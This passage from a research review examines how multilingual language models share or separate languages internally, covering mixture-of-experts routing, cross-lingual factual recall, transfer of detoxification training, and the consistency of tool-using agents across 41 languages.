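When Blevins and colleagues trained 16 experts on one language each, perplexity was higher than with bilingual experts for 15 of the 16 languages, and for some it was higher than in the dense model. Swahili was the exception, perhaps because its partner was Vietnamese, a distant language. At a fixed total budget, a bilingual expert trains for twice as many steps as a monolingual one. If its two languages receive similar amounts of text, it trains on about as much of each as a monolingual expert would, plus text in a related language. Separating the languages therefore lost useful transfer between them. The monolingual experts still weren't fully independent, since they all started from a model trained on the languages together.

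### Learned and imposed divisions

X-MOD gives each language a module of the same size at every depth, whereas trained routers separate languages mostly in late layers and, in several models, also in early ones. If X-MOD's layers behave like those of Qwen3, its middle-layer modules probably contribute the least. X-MOD is still closer than X-ELM to the division that routers learn, because all languages share most of its weights. X-ELM also splits the middle layers, although the arithmetic experts in those layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite serve several languages.

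Some newer designs separate languages in the same layers where routers tend to separate them. Deng and colleagues cite work from 2025 that allocates experts to each layer according to how similar the languages are in that layer. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) proposes merging the lower and middle layers of several translation models into a common trunk and choosing the version of the last few layers based on the target language.

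Another approach is to add experts whose use is learned during training. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how much loss rose on the same 12 languages when the training mixture expanded to 200 languages. The number of parameters active for each token and the amount of text in each original language were held constant.

| Experts per layer | Increase in loss |
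| --- | --- |
| 1 (dense) | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

With 32 experts, the penalty from adding languages fell by 83%. Repeating one model size with three random seeds gave reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%. Adding experts helped more with 200 languages than with 12 on a grammar test, but less on two tests of commonsense reasoning. The models with more experts also store many more parameters, so the extra capacity could explain the result even if no expert specializes in a language.

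Averages can also hide losses in individual languages. Dag and colleagues expanded one 32-expert model from 50 to 200 languages and increased its training until the original languages had recovered their average loss, which took 1.92 times the computation. At that point, 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before, and restoring all of them took 2.32 times the computation. Reserving a module for each language might protect the weaker languages better, but Dag and colleagues compared learned routing only with dense models.

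Deng and colleagues compared training separate parts with encouraging shared ones, though only when adapting existing models. One of their baselines, RISE, trains the experts that serve a particular language. It improved average accuracy over ordinary training by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while aligning the use of shared task experts improved it by 2.0 to 2.7. The better-performing method was their own, and the tasks were mostly mathematics, logic and general knowledge, which may favour shared experts. Khandelwal and colleagues tested reading comprehension and grammar in languages new to the model, and got better results from training language-specific and shared experts together than from training the language-specific ones alone.

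## What carries over from one language to another

If two languages share a mechanism, changing it by training in one should also change the model's behavior in the other. A fact learned from English text should be available in Turkish, and a habit trained in English should also appear in Turkish. Researchers can test this by training or questioning a model in one language and observing it in another, without first locating any components. The results are harder to interpret than those of a patching experiment, because a model can behave similarly in two languages without shared circuitry, or differently even when some circuitry is shared.

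Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that they often fail to state a fact in one language that they can state in another. Some of this inconsistency comes from changes in wording rather than language. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, found that multilingual BERT and XLM-R often gave different answers to two wordings of the same question in English, and did so even more often in 45 other languages. Translation also changes the wording, so a fair test has to compare inconsistency across translations with inconsistency across paraphrases in the same language.

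### The stages of factual recall

To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to identify the subject (France) and the relation (capital), retrieve the answer, and express it in the output language. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan et al., 2024) examines these stages in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, using English and ten other languages. XGLM and EuroLLM predict the next token, while mT5 has an encoder that processes the whole input before a decoder generates the answer.

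Researchers first added noise to the subject's tokens, which disrupted the answer, and then restored the original states in one place at a time. In EuroLLM and mT5, restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token recovered much of the answer, as earlier work had found for English in GPT-2. XGLM had no such site. In the later layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, the answer came mainly from attention heads in English, but from feed-forward blocks in most other languages.

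To find out which stages the languages share, Fierro and colleagues copied the state at the last token of an English prompt into a prompt in another language. The table gives two of their examples, each with the type of answer such patches often produced.

| English source | Prompt that received the state | Answer after patching | Content of the copied state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "France's capital is" | Spanish for "Germany's capital is" | "Berlin", in English | Relation and output language |
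| "France's capital is" | Spanish for "France's official language is" | "París", in Spanish | Relation only |

In the first example, the state can't have contained the answer "Paris" yet, because the model gave Germany's capital. The state worked like an instruction to give the capital in English, which later layers applied to the subject in the Spanish prompt. Such a state is called a function vector. Since an instruction formed in English works on a subject named in Spanish, the model must represent subjects and relations in compatible ways in the two languages. The last stage, which expresses the answer, depends on the language.

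Patches in the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM produced the second type of answer, so in these models the relation reaches the last token before the output language does. Dumas and colleagues had found that in translation, the output language reached the last token before the concept did. The two results are compatible if the last token first receives whatever defines the task, since in translation the output language is part of the task. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time.

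All the patches came from English, so the experiments don't directly test sharing between, say, Korean and Turkish. Fierro and colleagues also studied only facts that the models recalled correctly. XGLM recalled 1,812 facts in English but only six in Japanese, so they excluded Japanese for that model. A compatible format doesn't mean that the model uses knowledge learned from English when it answers in Spanish, because it may have learned about Germany separately from Spanish text. In Gaber and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, exposure to the facts in English hardly improved answers in Arabic.

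### Why an answer is missing in one language

A model that answers a question in English but not in Korean could fail for at least three reasons:

- The fact is absent. The model saw it too rarely in Korean, and what it learned from English text isn't available to Korean prompts.
- The model doesn't reach the shared mechanism. It has the fact in usable form, but the Korean prompt doesn't activate the retrieval process strongly enough.
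- The answer is lost on the way out. The middle layers contain the right answer, but the late layers produce a different one.

The best evidence that models lack some facts in some languages comes from training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested checkpoints of OLMo 7B, a model trained mostly on English, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact and language, they counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. In Russian, the model recalled almost every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents. English accuracy reached about 80% within the first 209 billion tokens and then hardly rose, but most other languages remained far behind. The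 ability to recall a fact in English evidently did little to make up for rare exposure to it in another language.

The model recalled some facts that appeared in few documents, and Liu and colleagues attribute these exceptions mainly to transfer from English. For each language, they chose the document count that best separated recalled from unrecalled facts, then examined the recalled facts below that cut-off. Languages other than English had between 134 (French) and 384 (Catalan) such facts. The model's states for a fact and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong.

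But the cut-offs range from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic, so a fact with 3,000 Arabic documents still counts as rare. Many of the exceptions also concerned continents or religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess is often right. Languages written in the Latin alphabet had exceptions in more kinds of questions, perhaps because names such as "Bulgaria" look much the same in all of them. The counts for these languages are also less reliable, since a document containing "France" and "Paris" could be in French or English.

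In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.2 3B about ten kinds of facts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and the model got 21.3% right. They then used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer had appeared inside the model when it made an error. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, so the model seems to have lost it later. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never became the top prediction.

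That larger group includes both facts the model lacks and facts it has but didn't retrieve. Some evidence of failed retrieval comes from an earlier step in recall. At layer 16, the word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top decoded token at the last position for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of non-English prompts. Lu and colleagues tried to strengthen this step with a recall vector. They averaged the model's last-token states at layer 3 over many prompts that each included five worked examples, doubled the result, and added it at the same layer when the model processed prompts without examples.

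The recall vector made the correct English answer appear more often in the middle layers and improved final accuracy in all five languages. The vector was an average over all the languages and kinds of facts, so it could hardly supply the answer to a particular question. The model must already have had at least some of the facts it seemed to lack. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the 78.3% were absent from the model, and they tested only one model.

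Lu and colleagues also tried to recover answers lost in the late layers. When they asked the model to translate the expected English answer directly, it succeeded 56.1% of the time, far more often than it answered the original questions correctly. Translation and recall used the same late layers, but the neurons in those layers responded quite differently, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The researchers subtracted the average state during recall from the average state during translation and added the difference at layer 21. Among questions where the correct English answer had appeared, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. Using this translation vector together with the recall vector raised overall accuracy by 19.0 points on average, and by 37.6 points in the lowest-performing language, although putting five examples in the prompt worked better than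 the recall vector.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, found the same kind of late failure in Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M. To separate the stages of recall, they compared the models' internal states across languages for the same fact, for different facts with the same relation (such as the capitals of two countries), and for facts with different relations. In Llama 2, states for different relations became much less alike around layer 9, while states for two capitals stayed similar. The states for two capitals diverged from layer 12, which suggests that the model was retrieving the answer. States for the same fact stayed similar across languages until about layer 28, where the model began to adapt the answer to the output language.

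When the models answered a question correctly in English but not in another language, the correct answer on average moved up the ranking of possible answers in the middle layers before a wrong one overtook it near the end. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but wrote the Chinese word for Toronto.

To bypass the faulty late layers, Wang and colleagues fitted a linear function for each language,

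final state ≈ W·h_n + b,

where h_n is the state after layer n. They used 25 correctly answered questions per relation and set n to 30 of 32 layers in Llama 2 and 21 of 24 in BLOOM. The shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Translating the questions into English with Google Translate and the answers back gave only 53.9% and 28.0%.

These gains remove about 16% of the errors in Llama 2 and 15% in BLOOM, not far below the share of late failures that Lu and colleagues found in a different model. A linear function can't repair every late failure, so the true share of late failures is probably higher. Wang and colleagues call the switch to the output language the main point of failure, but that conclusion partly follows from their choice of questions. They analysed only questions that the models could answer in English, which left out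 facts the models didn't know in any language.

### A shared circuit for two-step questions

*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces how Qwen2.5 7B handles two-fact questions in eight languages. For example, to name the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, the model has to identify the country and then recall its capital. It answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

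Patching every neuron separately would take far too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = gradient of the score with respect to the activation × (activation in the correct run − activation in the failing run).

If the score rises by 0.2 for each unit of a neuron's activation, and the activation is 3 units higher in the correct run, the estimated effect of patching it is 0.6. A single backward pass gives this rate of change, the gradient, for every component. The estimate is reliable only if the score changes roughly in proportion to the activation. After finding the components with the largest effects, Sun and colleagues repeated the calculation to find which earlier components influenced them.

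Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. The languages also shared many important neurons, including one that responded to text about the United States and another that responded just before "Washington". Switching off the top 50 neurons or the top 40 heads reduced accuracy to almost zero, while switching off random ones had little effect.

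In the failing Italian example, an attention head attended to information about Canada instead of America, as it had in the English run. When Sun and colleagues amplified the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" ones, the model answered "Washington". They conclude that the knowledge is present in all languages, but the model fails to retrieve it when attention heads attend to the wrong information.

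The intervention supports only half of this conclusion. Amplifying the "America" neurons gives the model the intermediate answer it had failed to find. The result shows that the model can get from country to capital in Italian, but not that it could have got from Anna Faris to America when prompted in Italian.

To repair the circuit, the researchers trained only the most important heads on 2,000 Japanese questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

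| Weights trained | English | Japanese | Average of eight languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| All | 12.3 | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| 40 most important heads | 27.4 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| 100 least important heads | 26.7 | 17.1 | 17.6 |

Training on questions in Japanese, or in any of six other languages, improved performance in all the remaining languages. Arabic questions helped Vietnamese more than Arabic. The training could have repaired a shared circuit, but much of the gain may come from something more general, such as practice with the question format. Training the 100 least important heads gave about two thirds of the gain. English also improved by more than 4 points, although under the shared-circuit explanation its pathway already worked.

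Training the 40 heads seems to work better than training the rest of the network. But the comparison with training all the weights exaggerates the advantage, because that run badly damaged the model. Its English score on MMLU, a test with four answer choices per question, fell from 74.7% to 6.1%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required format.

### Preference training in one language

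Training on behaviour can carry over much further than training on facts. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained multilingual models to avoid toxic text using only English examples. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of continuations where one is better than the other. For each pair, it reduces

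loss = −log σ(β·[log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))]),

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the original model, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that controls how strongly the training penalizes departures from the original. The loss falls when the good continuation gains probability relative to the bad one. After this training, the probability that mGPT would produce a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. BLOOM, Llama 3 and Aya 23 also became less toxic in languages other than English.

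Li, Yong and Bach attribute the transfer of English detoxification training to other languages to the "dual multilinguality" of feed-forward layers. They identified neurons that promote toxic words in several languages and found that prompts in several languages activate them. If English training makes such a neuron less active, the neuron should also promote toxic words less in Spanish. Changing these neurons' activations directly affected toxicity in multiple languages, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than the transfer alone. Languages also benefited more from the English training when the model's internal states for their sentences were easier to match with those for the English translations.

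Later work suggests that the explanation is incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) that reduced activity in the most toxic neurons accounts for only a minority of DPO's effect, and that small changes spread over many other neurons account for much of the rest. They studied English text, so their results don't show whether those smaller changes carry over between languages. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández confirmed in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) that detoxification training in English reduces toxicity in other languages, with larger reductions in languages that had more pretraining text. But the models often became worse at writing in languages other than English. Part of the reduction in toxicity could be a side effect of this, because a model that writes less fluently may also produce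 fewer recognisable insults.

Refusal of harmful requests also appears to be partly shared across languages.

Preference training doesn't always transfer between languages, even with the same method. When Sun and colleagues applied DPO to their Japanese two-step questions, accuracy in Japanese rose from 10.0% to 24.1%, while accuracy in English fell from 23.0% to 15.5%. Avoiding toxic words may need only a broad change to components that many languages use, whereas answering a question needs the right fact. The studies used different models and training data, so the kind of task may not be the only reason the results differ.

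### Tool-using agents in 41 languages

An agent can give the same answer in two languages after taking different steps. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* compares those steps, using tasks in 41 languages. The models could call five tools: Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish. The tools never ran, so the study measures which actions a model chooses, not how it responds to their results.

To compare two sequences of actions, the study uses

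similarity = 2 × number of matching steps ÷ total number of steps in both sequences.

For example, "Translate, Search, Finish" and "Search, Finish" have two matching steps and five steps in total, so their similarity is 0.8. A model doesn't always repeat its own steps when it gets the same prompt twice. The study therefore ran every task twice in each language and defined

retention = similarity between languages ÷ similarity between two runs in the same language.

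Four models with 24 billion or more parameters kept between 71% and 73% when they always chose the most likely next token. Some smaller models fell outside this range. The four larger models' average similarity was 0.61 between languages and 0.84 within a single language.

The percentage makes the models seem more consistent than they are because, with only five tools and short sequences, even unrelated tasks often lead to similar steps. The study estimated this chance agreement at about 0.56 by pairing sequences from different tasks. Subtracting it from both averages gives a retention of (0.61 − 0.56) ÷ (0.84 − 0.56), or roughly 18%. The study also reports that correcting for chance lowers retention about fivefold. Changing the language therefore removes most of the agreement that depends on the particular task.

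Translate was the most common tool in all five existing benchmarks, though not in the one built for the study. One experiment removed the Translate tool and another required it as the first step, to test whether translating into English makes agents more consistent. Removing it seemed to increase similarity between languages in all four models, by 0.020 to 0.062. But it also made the sequences shorter, and short sequences tend to be more alike.

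The study corrected for this by grouping pairs of sequences by length and weighting the groups so that both conditions had the same mix of lengths. One can adjust either condition to match the other, which gives two estimates.

| Model | Non-English tasks that already began with Translate | Change in similarity without Translate | Change in similarity with Translate required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
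| Sarvam-M | 43% | +0.002, +0.006 | +0.011, +0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | −0.043, −0.035 | +0.064, +0.067 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | −0.051, +0.012 | +0.024, +0.015 |
| Qwen3 235B | 84% | −0.023, +0.066 | −0.011, −0.012 |

The study accepts a result only if both estimates have the same sign. By that rule, removing Translate made only Gemma less consistent. The study also claims harm in Llama and Qwen because similarity fell on four of six benchmarks in each, which is fairly weak evidence. Models without Translate also used other tools more, such as Search or Summarize, so they may still have done some of the work in English.

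Requiring translation had a clearer effect. It made three of the models more consistent and Qwen slightly less so. It helped on the most benchmarks for the two models that had translated least often before, and on the fewest for Qwen. The researchers had predicted this relationship before testing the last two models. Sarvam followed the requirement on only 81% of non-English tasks, versus about 99% for the others, so its figures may understate the effect.

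Models also rarely reasoned in other languages, even when told to write their reasoning in the language of the task. When that language called for a non-Latin script, Gemma used one in 0.79% of cases and Sarvam in 0.08%.

If an agent performs consistently across languages because it explicitly translates its tasks, that consistency is not evidence of shared circuitry. Once the agent has written an English version of a Hindi task, it can continue from the English text. A set of monolingual models with a translator in front would become more consistent in the same way.

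### When transfer is evidence of shared circuitry

Tests of transfer are most informative when the model couldn't have learned the same thing from text in the second language. Gaber and colleagues used invented facts, which a model can't have read about in Arabic unless the researchers put them there. A model can learn well-known facts, such as the capital of France, separately from French and English text. Names that are similar across languages and small sets of possible answers can also make transfer look stronger than it is.

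To show that languages share a component behind a trained behaviour, changing that component should affect several languages in the same specific way. Higher overall scores are probably not enough, since training unimportant heads also raised them. Lower toxicity isn't enough either if the model has also become less fluent. The evidence is better when researchers identify components in one language, change them, and get the predicted effect in another while unrelated abilities stay intact. The toxicity neurons partly meet this standard, as do Fierro and colleagues' patches, in which an instruction formed in English retrieved the right attribute of a subject named in another language.

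A lack of transfer between languages does not by itself show that a model has separate modules for them. Llama 2 lost some answers in its late layers after they had appeared in a region that its languages share, and a test of its final answers would count these as missing knowledge. Scoring can also produce apparent failures. In the agent study, GPT-OSS-120B produced no readable action on 76.4% of its runs. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its measured accuracy 26-fold but hardly changed its accuracy on the runs that the scoring program could read.

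Languages might also share the procedure for looking up a fact without sharing the facts themselves. This would explain why Fierro and colleagues found compatible instructions while invented facts barely transferred in the other study, although the two studies used different models. Researchers could test this by teaching a model an invented fact in English only, asking about it in Arabic, and patching in the subject's state from the English prompt. If the model then answered correctly in Arabic, the later stages of recall would be shared, and only the link from the Arabic name to the fact would be missing.
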